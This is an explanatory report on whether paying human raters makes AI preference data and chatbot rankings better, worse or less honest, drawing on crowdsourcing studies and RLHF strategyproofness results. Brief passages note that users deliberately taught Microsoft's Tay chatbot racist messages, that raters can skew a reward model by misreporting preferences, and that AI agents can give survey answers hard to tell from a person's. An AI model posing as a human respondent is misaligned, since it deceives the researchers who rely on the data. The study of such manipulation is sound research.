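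Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009, and later versions asked people to pick out objects such as cars and street signs. Visitors had to answer to use the website, but their answers could still be very accurate. The task took seconds, and people who answered carelessly had to try again.

This success would be hard to repeat with preference data, because preferences don't have correct answers the way scanned words do. If a website made visitors compare chatbot answers before letting them in, a few obvious pairs would catch random clicking, but visitors in a hurry would still have an incentive to answer the difficult ones without thinking.

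### Employers' orders

Employers can demand much more than a few seconds of work. When Meta began logging its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements in 2026, it collected an accurate record of what they did, whatever they thought of the programme. The quality of the data depends on whether people work differently when they know they are being recorded. Once Meta's staff could pause the logging, they had good reason to do so during sensitive tasks, so the records may have left out some of the most important work. No public evidence shows how much pausing or changed behaviour reduced the quality of the data.

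Ordering people to give judgements may provoke more resistance. Stukas, Young and Nagpal surveyed about 300 people who volunteered through a large Australian company. Their paper, *Perceptions of Pressure to Volunteer in an Employee Volunteering Program*, suggests that feeling pressured by an employer may weaken people's intention to volunteer again. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to be pressured, and employees who disliked volunteering may have noticed the pressure more.

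How much reluctant raters would damage a reward model depends on what they do. Suppose 80 per cent of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives A a lead of about 1.4 points. If an employer orders all its staff to rate answers and 30 per cent of them click at random, A wins 71 per cent of the comparisons and its lead shrinks to about 0.9 points. The model still scores A higher, but by less than it should.

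If the same 30 per cent were angry enough to pick the answer they thought was worse, A would win only 62 per cent of the time, and its lead would fall to about 0.5 points. Test questions with obvious answers would expose both groups if they behaved the same way throughout, but not employees who answered the easy questions properly and the rest badly out of annoyance.

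## Does payment make preference data and model ratings better or worse?

Payment usually gets people to do more work, and it can make their work more accurate on tasks where extra effort helps. There is little evidence that it makes the same person more careless. But it can make a set of ratings worse, because it attracts people who know less about the task and gives poor raters a reason to stay. No published experiment seems to have paid a random selection of volunteers for comparing AI answers, so most of the evidence comes from similar tasks.

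### Quality without an answer key

Raters have no answer key when they judge which of two chatbot replies is more tactful, so what counts as a good rating depends on why the developer wants the judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play.

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check the work | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension: raters judge as the designers would | People likely to match the designers | Compare it with the designers' own answers | Mostly error |
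| Evidence: raters help to establish a fact, or what the public thinks | Experts for facts, a cross-section of people for public opinion | See whether raters agree, but only on questions of fact | Error on facts, real variety in opinion |
| Authority: raters decide how the system should behave, on behalf of the public | A random or representative group | Agreement is not a useful test | A dispute to settle by a fair procedure, such as a vote |

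The same change in pay could therefore improve the data for one purpose and worsen it for another. Suppose a company starts paying raters and this replaces opinionated volunteers with workers who follow the instructions closely. The data gets better if raters are meant to apply the designers' judgement, but it may get worse if they are meant to represent the public, even though the new raters agree with one another more often.

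Developers can also check whether each rater's scores are consistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had scored the same or nearly the same material more than once. One rater gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request in different words. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing, the harm scores differed by more than 15 points out of 100 in 29 per cent of cases.

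Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of these answers aren't preferences. People often have no opinion about a greeting, but the task requires a score, so they make one up. On harder questions, they may form a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. The inconsistencies also appeared among raters who had passed attention checks, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that raters were careless. Higher pay might make people read more carefully, but those without an opinion would still have none to report.

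Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. They weren't necessarily better judges. Someone who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 will look very consistent, because their scores have little room to differ. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

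### The case against relying on pay

Santy and colleagues think pay reduces workers' interest, which makes the data worse. They want developers to design tasks that people find worthwhile and to use payments sparingly, as a nudge.

The argument that paid data is worse depends partly on defining quality as "naturalness", meaning how people behave in their ordinary activities without artificial constraints or incentives. Paid data is almost automatically worse by this definition. The definition makes sense for teaching a model how people write, but much less sense for checking an answer against a long company policy, because nobody does that for enjoyment.

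Santy and colleagues' comparison of Wikipedia and Reddit with paid platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) can't isolate the effect of pay, because the people and the tasks differ too. Wikipedia's editors write whole passages and correct one another's mistakes, while MTurk workers typically do small, repetitive tasks that someone else has designed. They also say that freelance sites, which pay more than MTurk for larger projects, often get better work, which suggests that breaking work into tiny pieces may lower quality more than paying for it does.

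In an experiment described in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), telling paid workers that their task had a worthwhile purpose didn't make them noticeably more accurate than giving them no explanation. This suggests that interest in a task's purpose may not be the main source of quality. The workers marked the centres of cells in images, and a third group was led to believe that their labels would go to waste. That group was less accurate than the group given no explanation, which was the only clear difference in accuracy between the groups. The researchers could measure accuracy only for people who chose to take part, so a purpose might still help by attracting different people.

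### Does more pay buy more care?

In 2009, Mason and Watts reported two experiments on MTurk in which higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others. Paying workers only after they completed a batch of tasks produced better work, for less money, than paying them for each task.

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) found that higher pay could also improve quality. The researchers hid 20 spelling mistakes in an article and paid MTurk workers 50 cents to find them. They offered some workers another dollar for finding at least three-quarters of the mistakes that other workers found. These workers caught 1.3 more mistakes on average than those offered no bonus. Paying the extra dollar regardless of how many mistakes workers found worked about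 as well but cost more. A bonus of 5 cents made little or no difference.

Workers seem to have been careful partly because they feared that the researchers would reject their work. When the researchers guaranteed the 50 cents to anyone who found a single mistake, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer. Ho and colleagues explain this with a model in which each worker chooses a level of quality, q, to make the following as large as possible:

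p·Pr(base | q) + b·Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the basic payment, b is the bonus, and the two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about the chance of receiving each payment for work of quality q. The term c(q) is the amount of money that would make up for the effort of doing work of that quality. Suppose a worker thinks that being careful raises the chance of acceptance from 80 to 95 per cent, and would need 15 cents to make up for the extra effort. With a basic payment of 50 cents, being careful adds only 7.5 cents to the payment the worker can expect, so the worker rushes. With a basic payment of $1.50, it adds 22.5 cents, so the worker takes care.

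For a volunteer, p and b are zero, so only c(q) matters, and it can be negative if the person enjoys doing the job well. Crowding out would mean that payment reduces this enjoyment and so raises c(q). Ho and colleagues couldn't test for this because everyone in their experiments was paid.

The bonus also helped workers spot differences between pairs of pictures, but it barely improved their transcription of handwriting or strongly accented speech. Workers transcribed only about 75 per cent of the spoken words correctly, so they had room to improve, but those who spent longer did no better. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses help when extra effort produces better work. They suggest first running a small trial to see whether people who take longer do better work.

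Spending more time probably improves some comparisons of AI answers more than others. A rater who checks the facts in two long replies will catch more errors with more time, but an extra five minutes may not help a rater decide which of two jokes is funnier. Developers could therefore get more from paying extra for fact-checking than for judgements of taste.

### An experiment with people who agreed to help

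Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of crowding out in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*. They recruited 2,280 Americans for a short survey that paid $2, then asked whether they would give a few minutes to help with a good cause. The 1,491 who agreed each wrote a message asking people to donate to a food bank. They randomly offered some of these writers up to $1 depending on how well the message scored, plus $10 if it was among the 20 best. They also told some writers that people would judge the messages and others that an AI system would.

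When people judged the messages, writers offered money spent about 42 seconds (14 per cent) longer on them than writers who were not. Their messages scored only 0.7 points higher out of 100, which could easily be chance. The money didn't reduce the time people spent on an optional extra task or the amount they gave to the charity. A week later, the researchers invited everyone to write a slogan for no pay. Those who had been offered money spent slightly longer on it than the others, though this could also be chance. If the payment had damaged their willingness to help, they should have spent less time on it.

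This is good evidence that a small bonus doesn't make willing helpers give less. But everyone had received $2 for the survey, so nobody was a pure volunteer. People also learned about the bonus only after agreeing to help, so the experiment can't show whether advertising the bonus would have put some of them off.

Among people offered money, those who expected an AI system to judge their work spent 23 seconds less on it than those who expected human judges. If the type of judge made no difference, a gap this large would appear in roughly one experiment in twelve. The gap was larger among people who cared less about food shortages, who spent 36 to 40 seconds less when AI was the judge, whether or not they were paid. Participants doubted that AI could recognise a good message, and telling them that it would look for human qualities such as sympathy didn't help.

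AI developers have reason to check raters' work with AI because it is cheap and fast. Abel and colleagues' results suggest that doing so could cancel part of a bonus's effect. But participants in that study wrote appeals, which is different from choosing between two answers, and spending extra time was only weakly related to better messages.

### Paid and unpaid raters on the same task

In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), Mao, Kamar and colleagues compared volunteers and paid workers on a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which members of the public look for planets around distant stars by finding dips in graphs of the stars' brightness. A star dims slightly when a planet passes in front of it. Astronomers had added simulated dips to some graphs, so the researchers knew the right answers for those. They randomly assigned 356 MTurk workers to one of three payment schemes, each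 worth about $5 an hour, and compared their work with the volunteers' earlier work.

| Terms | Share of marks that were correct | Share of dips found | Average time per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | 66% | 52% | 50 seconds |
| Paid for each mark | 64% | 49% | 28 seconds |
| Paid for each graph | 66% | 45% | 21 seconds |
| Paid by the minute | 71% | 50% | 35 seconds |

Overall, the paid workers did about as well as the volunteers and worked faster. Paying for each mark led workers to make about 40 per cent more marks than paying by the minute, and more of their marks were wrong. Workers paid for each graph hurried and missed the most dips. Paying for each comparison of AI answers may encourage the same haste.

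The volunteers' accuracy fell less as the graphs became harder to read, perhaps because some of them were keen amateur astronomers. Their version of the website sometimes asked extra questions, which may explain part of the extra time they took. Mao and colleagues assigned only the paid workers at random, so their results are stronger evidence about how to pay people than about whether to pay them.

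Other comparisons of paid and unpaid contributors have had mixed results. *Comparing Generic and Community-Situated Crowdsourcing for Data Validation* (2020) cites several earlier studies in which volunteers were often as reliable as paid workers, but took longer and were more likely to leave tasks unfinished. On Drafty, the public spreadsheet of computer science professors, unpaid contributors were more accurate than paid ones, but they also knew more about the subject.

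*Quizz* (2015) suggests another reason why unpaid contributors can do better. In its quizzes, unpaid users who knew little about a subject tended to drop out, while similar paid workers kept going because they were still earning. The unpaid users who remained typically answered within 10 seconds, apparently from knowledge, while paid workers took about a minute. Payment can therefore lower average quality without making anyone less careful, by keeping people who would otherwise have left. It's unclear how well this self-selection would work for preference data, since raters may not realise that they are bad at a task with no right answers.

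Paid raters also vary widely. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) compared 708 MTurk workers with 156 professional annotators at four companies on the same medical images. With only brief written instructions, the professionals had a median of 307 severe errors, compared with 549 for the MTurk workers. Most preference data for the leading models comes from specialist vendors, so experiments on MTurk may make paid feedback look worse than it is.

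### Careless votes

People who contribute for free don't always take care. For *RoboCrowd* (Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), researchers put a pair of robot arms in a university café and let visitors operate them to produce training data. Over two weeks, 231 people took part without pay, though they could keep any sweets they picked up. They spent 36 per cent of their time playing freely instead of doing the tasks the researchers had set.

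Visitors to Chatbot Arena (now Arena) similarly came to use the models for free and had no particular reason to vote carefully. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated how careless voting might affect its rankings. They replaced some of about 55,000 real votes on 64 models with random ones and recalculated the positions of three models. When 10 per cent of votes were random, one model rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st.

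Random votes help no particular model, so they are unlikely to make a poor model look like one of the best. They mainly pull the scores closer together, which means models that were already close can change places by luck. The three models in the simulation together appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of the votes, which made their positions less secure. Zhao and colleagues had no way to estimate how many real voters are careless, so the simulation's 10 per cent share of random votes is an assumption.

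Careless votes are hard to filter out because careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, gave them unlimited time, and let them ask for clarification. The students still agreed only slightly more often than chance, and on some measures less often. So a project that threw out votes for disagreeing with the majority would lose many honest ones.

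A ranking can also depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched for the votes that most affected Chatbot Arena's ranking and found that removing 2 of 57,477 changed which model came first. In both votes, the second-place model had lost to a far weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets strongly affect Bradley–Terry scores, so removing these two moved the second-place model into first.

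The two leading models were nearly tied, and the researchers deliberately looked for the most damaging votes to remove. Removing two votes at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. Rankings can also be fragile without careless voters. Huang and colleagues found that removing 17 of about 110,000 basketball games changed which team ranked first.

The rankings from MT-bench, a test in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, were much more stable than Arena's. Changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. The expert judges, the better questions and the larger gaps between the six models may all have contributed, so this isn't evidence that paying voters would make Arena more reliable.

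Researchers testing whether payment improves ratings also need to allow for changes in people's standards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied nearly 1.3 million unpaid Chatbot Arena votes comparing models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who said both answers were bad rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, probably because they had got used to better AI.

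The share of "both are bad" votes could rise by about 10 percentage points in six months without any payment, so a project that started paying its raters and compared their verdicts with earlier ones might wrongly conclude that payment had made people more critical. Voters' choices of which answer was better showed no such drift in 2024, so a project could rely on those. It could also keep some raters unpaid, give both groups the same examples, and compare their verdicts from the same period.

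### More correct labels, but no more information

Payment can increase the number of correct labels while leaving a project with slightly less information. Suppose 1,000 volunteers each label ten items and are right 80 per cent of the time, giving 8,000 correct labels out of 10,000. The project then starts paying everyone, which drives off 200 volunteers and attracts 500 new people who also label ten items each but are right only 70 per cent of the time. The 800 remaining volunteers are as accurate as before and supply 6,400 correct labels, while the newcomers supply 3,500. Correct labels rise to 9,900, but wrong labels rise from 2,000 to 3,100.

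A useful measure of the information in the labels is n(2q − 1)², where n is the number of labels and q is their accuracy. If people pick between two answers at random, q is 0.5 and the measure is zero, however many labels they give.

| | Labels | Accuracy | n(2q − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before payment | 10,000 | 80% | 3,600 |
| After payment, all labels counted equally | 13,000 | About 76% | About 3,557 |
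| After payment, the two groups weighted separately | 8,000 and 5,000 | 80% and 70% | 2,880 + 800 = 3,680 |

The measure comes from a result that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Suppose n people independently label one item that has two possible answers, and the majority decides. Count each correct label as +1 and each wrong one as −1. The average label is then worth 2q − 1, and the majority goes wrong only if the total is zero or less, counting a tie as a mistake. Hoeffding's bound limits how likely that is:

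P(the majority is wrong) ≤ e^(−n(2q − 1)²/2)

A larger value of n(2q − 1)² therefore lowers the upper limit on the chance of a mistake. If the labels in the example are spread evenly over 1,000 items, each item has ten labels before payment, and the limit is 16.5 per cent. After payment each item has thirteen labels, and the limit is 16.9 per cent if all labels count equally, or 15.9 per cent with the best weights. Those weights are proportional to 2q − 1, which is 0.6 for the volunteers and 0.4 for the newcomers, so a volunteer's label counts one and a half times as much as a newcomer's.

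These limits are much higher than the true chance of a mistake. If a coin toss settles ties, that chance is about 2 per cent before payment, and about the same after it when labels are counted equally. The fall from 3,600 to 3,557 is too small to matter. But the project has gained almost nothing by paying for 13,000 labels, 8,000 of which it used to get for free.

The result depends heavily on how accurate the newcomers are. If they were right 75 per cent of the time, the measure would rise to about 4,100 even if all labels counted equally. If they were right only 60 per cent of the time, it would fall to about 2,590, below the 2,880 from the remaining volunteers alone. The project would then do better to ignore the newcomers' labels than to count them equally, but giving them a low weight would raise the measure to 3,080.

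To weight the groups, a project has to know who gave each label and roughly how accurate each group is. It could estimate accuracy with test questions, but it needs records to identify the raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that the datasets available to researchers don't reliably identify the rater behind each judgement. A project planning to introduce payment should record who gives each label before payment begins, or it may not be able to separate the two groups later.

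The calculation also assumes that people make mistakes independently. If most newcomers favour longer answers regardless of quality, collecting more of their labels won't cancel out the error. The calculation applies only when there is a correct answer. When raters are meant to represent the public, they can't be scored as 70 or 80 per cent accurate, and it matters more whether the group resembles the public.

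### Who volunteers and who works for pay

Abel and colleagues' experiment shows that asking for unpaid help can change who takes part. The 2,280 people who took the paid survey matched American adults in age, race and sex, but those who then agreed to help with the good cause did not. Women were about 9 percentage points more likely to agree than men, and graduates about 7 points more likely than non-graduates. Conservatives were about 9 points less likely to agree than liberals, and moderates about 11 or 12 points less likely. People who had volunteered for a charity were 19 points more likely to agree than those who hadn't.

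These differences would distort the results only a little. If half of those invited were women, women would make up about 53 or 54 per cent of the volunteers. But volunteers for an AI project can be far less representative of the population. In OpenAssistant's survey, 89 per cent of respondents identified as male, so a project's purpose and where people hear about it may affect who volunteers more than the lack of pay does.

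Suppose the public is evenly split between two styles of answer, with 60 per cent of men preferring A and 60 per cent of women preferring B. If 89 per cent of the raters are men, about 58 per cent of the judgements will favour A. A reward model trained on them would score A about 0.3 points higher than B and push the chatbot towards a style that half the public likes less. The developer could correct this by giving each woman's judgement about eight times the weight of each man's, but the result would then depend on very few women.

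Payment makes it easier to recruit a balanced group, because a project can invite people who have no interest in AI and can't afford to work for nothing. A paid group can still be unbalanced. Abel and colleagues' sample matched the population on three characteristics, but everyone in it had already joined a website for paid surveys. In the medical image study, professional annotators worked longer hours than MTurk workers and were more likely to depend on the income. A vendor with a small full-time workforce may therefore supply a very large dataset that reflects the tastes of relatively few people.

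How much this matters depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters fill. A developer who wants raters to apply its own policy doesn't need a cross-section of the public, and a small professional team may be ideal. If the raters are meant to have authority because they represent the public, neither an open call for volunteers nor a vendor's regular staff is enough. The developer would do better to invite people at random, as courts do for juries, and pay them enough that most can accept.

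## Does payment make feedback less honest?

Payment gives people a reason to lie about who they are to get work, and to hide shortcuts that let them earn more. Researchers have caught paid workers doing both. But they mostly studied only paid workers, so it is hard to tell how much of the dishonesty was due to payment. People can also report preferences they don't hold, for example by calling a decent answer terrible to change what a model learns. Payment gives them little reason to do that. The people with the most to gain from it are those who care how the model turns out, and many of them are volunteers.

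### False identities

AI developers often want raters of a particular kind, such as nurses or native speakers of Danish. On websites for paid online tasks, they may have to rely on what workers say about themselves. In *Lie for a Dime*, Chandler and Paolacci (2017) ran four studies on MTurk and found that a substantial number of participants misrepresented themselves to qualify, for instance by claiming to own a product. Some knew what to claim because the researchers had stated the requirement. Others worked it out after being turned away from a study, or from their experience of similar studies.

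Even a low rate of lying can leave a study with more impostors than genuine participants if few workers qualify for it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 workers are nurses and all of them sign up for a study of nurses, while 5 per cent of the other 980 falsely claim to be nurses and join too. The study then has 20 nurses and 49 impostors, so about 71 per cent of its participants are lying.

In *Assessing and overcoming participant dishonesty in online data collection*, Hydock (2017) measured this kind of lying using a database of about 45,000 MTurk workers who had given their age and gender in earlier studies. Hydock first offered 50 cents for a short survey advertised as for women only. Later, Hydock paid a new group 10 cents each to answer 12 questions about themselves, without revealing which one mattered, and invited the women to take the 50-cent survey. Hydock repeated this in a second experiment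 with people over 35.

| Whom the survey wanted | Participants whose earlier answers ruled them out, when the advert stated the rule | The same, when 12 questions hid the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 12.9% (31 of 240) | 1.9% (4 of 208) |
| People over 35 | 10.5% (13 of 124) | 0% (0 of 138) |

Some of these people weren't lying. Nine men who took the women's survey gave their gender as male at the end, so they had probably missed or ignored the rule. Without people like them, the figures under the open rule fall to about 9 per cent for gender and 4 per cent for age. These are shares of the people who took part, and nobody knows how many men saw the advert and didn't take the survey because it was for women.

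Hydock's experiments show that people lie less when they don't know which lie would earn them money. The experiments can't show whether people would have been more honest without pay, because Hydock paid everyone. A feedback project could copy the method by paying everyone for a short questionnaire, much as blood services can reward everyone who turns up. The project would have to vary the questions, since experienced workers may guess what a familiar questionnaire is for.

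People put more effort into fraud when there is more money to be made from it. *Lessons Learned Identifying and Controlling Fraudulent Participation in Online Randomized Trials* describes two linked, fully online medical trials for people with HIV. In 2023 and 2024, people who didn't qualify applied to the trials to collect the payments, seemingly as an organised group. The researchers enrolled ten of them and assigned four to treatment groups before noticing. *Safeguarding Online Research in Eating Disorders Against Fraud* cites a 2025 review in which 18 of 23 health studies that recruited online reported fraudulent responses. It also warns that AI agents can now give survey answers that are hard to tell from a person's.

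### Rented accounts on AI training platforms

Paid AI feedback has a similar problem. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on platforms such as Outlier, which hires people to train AI models and is owned by the data firm Scale AI. Outlier bases pay on what is customary in each worker's country, so the same task pays far more on a Spanish account than on a Kenyan one. So people in poorer countries buy accounts in other people's names, or work on someone else's account for a share of the pay. They disguise their location by routing their internet traffic through a home connection in the account's country.

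The reporters tested this market. One posed as a Spanish resident, and a man with a Kenyan phone number tried to open an Outlier account using the reporter's phone number and identity papers. The man said he obtained ten false accounts a day. Another seller took $100 for an account and never delivered it. The reporters also advertised for someone to work on an account for 40 per cent of its earnings. Six people from Kenya replied, including one who said a Canadian account owner already gave him 50 per cent and another who said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it checks every contributor's identity and closes accounts it finds suspicious.

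These conversations show that the market exists, but not how much of the platforms' work passes through it, because the sellers had reason to exaggerate and at least one was a swindler. The main incentive seems to be the difference in pay between countries. Paying everyone the same for the same task would remove much of the reason to pretend to be Spanish, but people would still have a reason to open a second account.

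Someone working on a rented account may do excellent work. If the task is to check a mathematical proof, the developer loses little by not knowing who did it. But if the developer wants to know which answers Spanish people prefer, the data will be wrong even if the worker chose carefully.

Unpaid projects give people no financial reason to pretend, but they often check identity less. A volunteer who wants more say over a model could easily open several accounts on a site that doesn't ask for ID.

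### Hidden use of chatbots

Workers paid a fixed sum per task can earn more per hour by having a chatbot do the work. At $1 per summary, a worker who takes ten minutes to write each one earns $6 an hour. Pasting the text into a chatbot and finishing in two minutes would raise that to $30.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked MTurk workers to summarise the abstracts of research papers, to see how many would use a language model. They recorded keystrokes, which can reveal pasted text, and used software to detect machine-written summaries. They estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. Summarising suits chatbots very well, so the rate may have been lower on other work.

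A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated chatbot use at about 30 per cent when workers received no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making chatbots harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half.

The 30 per cent may not have been dishonest, since nobody had told them not to use a chatbot and some may have thought of it as an ordinary tool, like a spelling checker. The roughly 15 per cent who used one despite a request not to, or despite an obstacle, are better evidence of dishonesty. Both estimates date from 2023 and are a poor guide to the current rate, because chatbots have since become far more capable and more widely used. More recently, hundreds of reviewers for the ICML conference used AI after agreeing not to.

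Those reviewers were unpaid, as were the OpenAssistant volunteers who pasted in ChatGPT's replies, so people will take this shortcut to meet an obligation or climb a leaderboard as well as to earn money. Neither of the 2023 studies of paid workers had an unpaid group, so they don't show whether payment makes the shortcut more common. Paying per task probably does, because an unpaid volunteer who finds the work tedious can stop.

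Stopping workers from using chatbots can also make the work worse. Chatbot-written summaries were good but resembled one another. When the researchers asked workers not to use chatbots, the summaries contained fewer of the keywords that carried essential information. Letting workers use chatbots, or replacing the workers with a chatbot, might be reasonable for a buyer who only wants good summaries, but not for one who wants to know what people think.

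Raters who let a chatbot choose for them damage preference data more than raters who click carelessly, because chatbots make similar choices. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and 30 per cent of raters don't read the answers. If those raters click at random, A still wins 57 per cent of the comparisons. If they all ask the same chatbot and it picks B, A wins only 42 per cent, and the reward model learns to score B higher. Chatbot use would also be harder to detect in comparisons than in written tasks, because a rater who clicks on one of two answers leaves no text to examine.

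### Who gains by misreporting a preference?

Paid raters with no stake in a model benefit from saving effort, but they usually gain nothing by making it favour one political party or writing style. Volunteers who joined because the model matters to them earn no money by rushing, but they do benefit if the model moves towards their own views. Volunteers may therefore have a stronger motive to misreport their preferences, even if they read every answer carefully. This is an inference from incentives, and testing it would require comparing the stated and private preferences of paid and unpaid raters.

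There is some evidence that people behave differently when they know an AI system will learn from them. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited people through Prolific to play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Participants played 24 rounds as the second player and received offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI system and half from people. Each participant was paid 5 per cent of what they had won in one randomly chosen round.

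In the first experiment, the researchers told 110 people that their choices would train an AI system they would face in a later session, and told 103 others nothing about training. Those who thought they were training the system rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less). They could have been trying to earn more later by training the system to make fairer offers. A second experiment therefore included a group who knew that only other people would face the system they trained. This group rejected unfair offers as often as people training a system for themselves, and both groups did so more often than people who weren't told about training.

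Participants gave up very little money by rejecting an offer. Rejecting $3 cost a participant 15 cents if the researchers picked that round and nothing otherwise, or about 0.6 cents on average. The people training AI also saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder, which may have made them feel watched and more anxious to look principled. Treiman and colleagues add that people may have trained the system fairly hoping others would do the same for them.

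Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found the same pattern across five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each experiment had about 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants who had trained the AI system also kept rejecting unfair offers more often in a later session, after the researchers told them their choices would no longer train anything. Feedback projects should therefore be wary of using people who have trained a model to show how people normally behave.

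Participants seem to have taught the AI system what they thought was right, with little calculation of what would earn them more. In three further experiments, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, told some participants that they would train an AI system to respond to offers, and that either they or other people would make those offers later. A selfish participant who expected to make the offers should have accepted low ones, so that the system would learn to accept them too. Participants rejected low offers instead.

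This evidence supports the idea that people try to steer AI, but not that volunteers do so more than paid workers. The participants in the 2023 experiments were paid workers, and they gave up money to steer it. It's also debatable whether they were dishonest. Someone who would take $2 from a stranger but doesn't want AI to make such offers may be sincerely saying how AI ought to behave, which many developers want to know. The change in behavior is a problem only if developers treat it as a record of how people act when no AI is learning from them.

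Unpaid people have steered AI with worse intentions. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Treiman and colleagues recount that users deliberately taught it racist and sexist messages, and that Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

### How one rater can sway a model

A way of combining people's reports is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proved that some existing RLHF methods aren't strategyproof. In the paper's model, every answer has measurable features, such as how detailed or warm it is, and each rater gives each feature a weight. The developer estimates each rater's weights from their comparisons of answers, then trains the model towards the answers with the highest total value to the raters.

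Suppose Ana cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth. The model can learn style A, which scores 0.5 on both, or style B, which scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. Style A is worth 0.5 to each rater, and style B is worth 0.75 to Ana and nothing to Ben. If both raters are honest, the developer picks A because its total is higher, at 1 compared with 0.75. Now suppose Ana pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail. Style A then appears to be worth nothing to her, because its warmth cancels out its detail. Its total falls to 0.5, so the developer picks B. The value Ana gets rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

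Raters never state their weights, but they can fake them through their choices. When two answers are equally detailed, Ana can pick the colder one. She can also exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than her feelings justify. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone with a slight preference for detailed answers picks them perhaps 60 per cent of the time. If Ana picks them every time, her estimated preference will be very strong.

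Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two methods built for raters who disagree are open to this kind of manipulation. Under one of them, a single strategic rater can make the result almost worthless to everyone else. In their example, the rater claims to care intensely about a feature nobody values, because it comes with something the rater likes a little. The damage is large because the others' preferences are so weak that one rater can appear to care as much as all of them combined. In a project with thousands of raters who have strong views, one person would usually have much less influence.

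### Why being strategyproof is costly

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that using only strategyproof methods in response can also produce very poor results. With k raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases give people no more than about 1/k of the value that the best choice would give them.

The proof turns an election into a rating problem. Each candidate becomes an answer the model could give, and each voter becomes a rater who values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and the rest at almost nothing. A strategyproof method of choosing an answer would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. But by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, if at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof voting rule is to always elect one particular voter's favourite.

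Suppose there are ten raters and the method always follows the first. That rater's favourite answer is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the other nine. The other nine share a favourite that is worth 1 to each of them and nearly 1 to the first rater. The method picks the first rater's favourite, which has a total value of about 1, although the other answer has a total value of nearly 10. A method could avoid following one person by only ever choosing between two answers fixed in advance, but everyone might dislike both. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem either, because a later version of the theorem covers rules that use chance.

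This worst-case result shows that no method can guarantee both honesty and good results in every situation. If the ten raters broadly agreed, following one of them would work well. A developer who wants both therefore has to assume something about the situation.

### Using the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that relies on the median, the middle value when people's reports are put in order. Suppose three raters want a chatbot's level of detail set at 2, 4 and 9, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own number. The mean is 5. If the third rater reports 21 instead of 9, the mean rises to 9, the level that rater wanted. The median is 4 either way. The third rater can't raise it, and reporting a number below 4 would lower it.

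The median's drawback is that it ignores how far the third rater's wishes are from everyone else's. Even when everyone is honest, it gives 4 rather than the average of 5.

The method estimates each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons, along with a range of weights that would also fit the data. It then takes the median across raters for each feature separately. Because the estimates are uncertain, it scores each behaviour under every set of medians the ranges allow and picks the behaviour with the highest worst-case score.

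The method assumes that a rater's values are a weighted sum of features the developer already knows, and that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Under these assumptions, the model becomes as warm as possible if the median weight for warmth is positive and as cold as possible if it is negative, and a rater can't gain by misreporting whether they want more or less warmth. But real features are often linked. For example, adding detail usually makes an answer longer, so a rater might lie about their preference on length to influence detail.

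The method also needs a lot of data from each person, covering the full range of behaviour that the model might learn. With d features and n comparisons from each rater, the limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The limit on how far the result falls short of the best possible is roughly proportional to

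√(d/k) + k·√(d/n)

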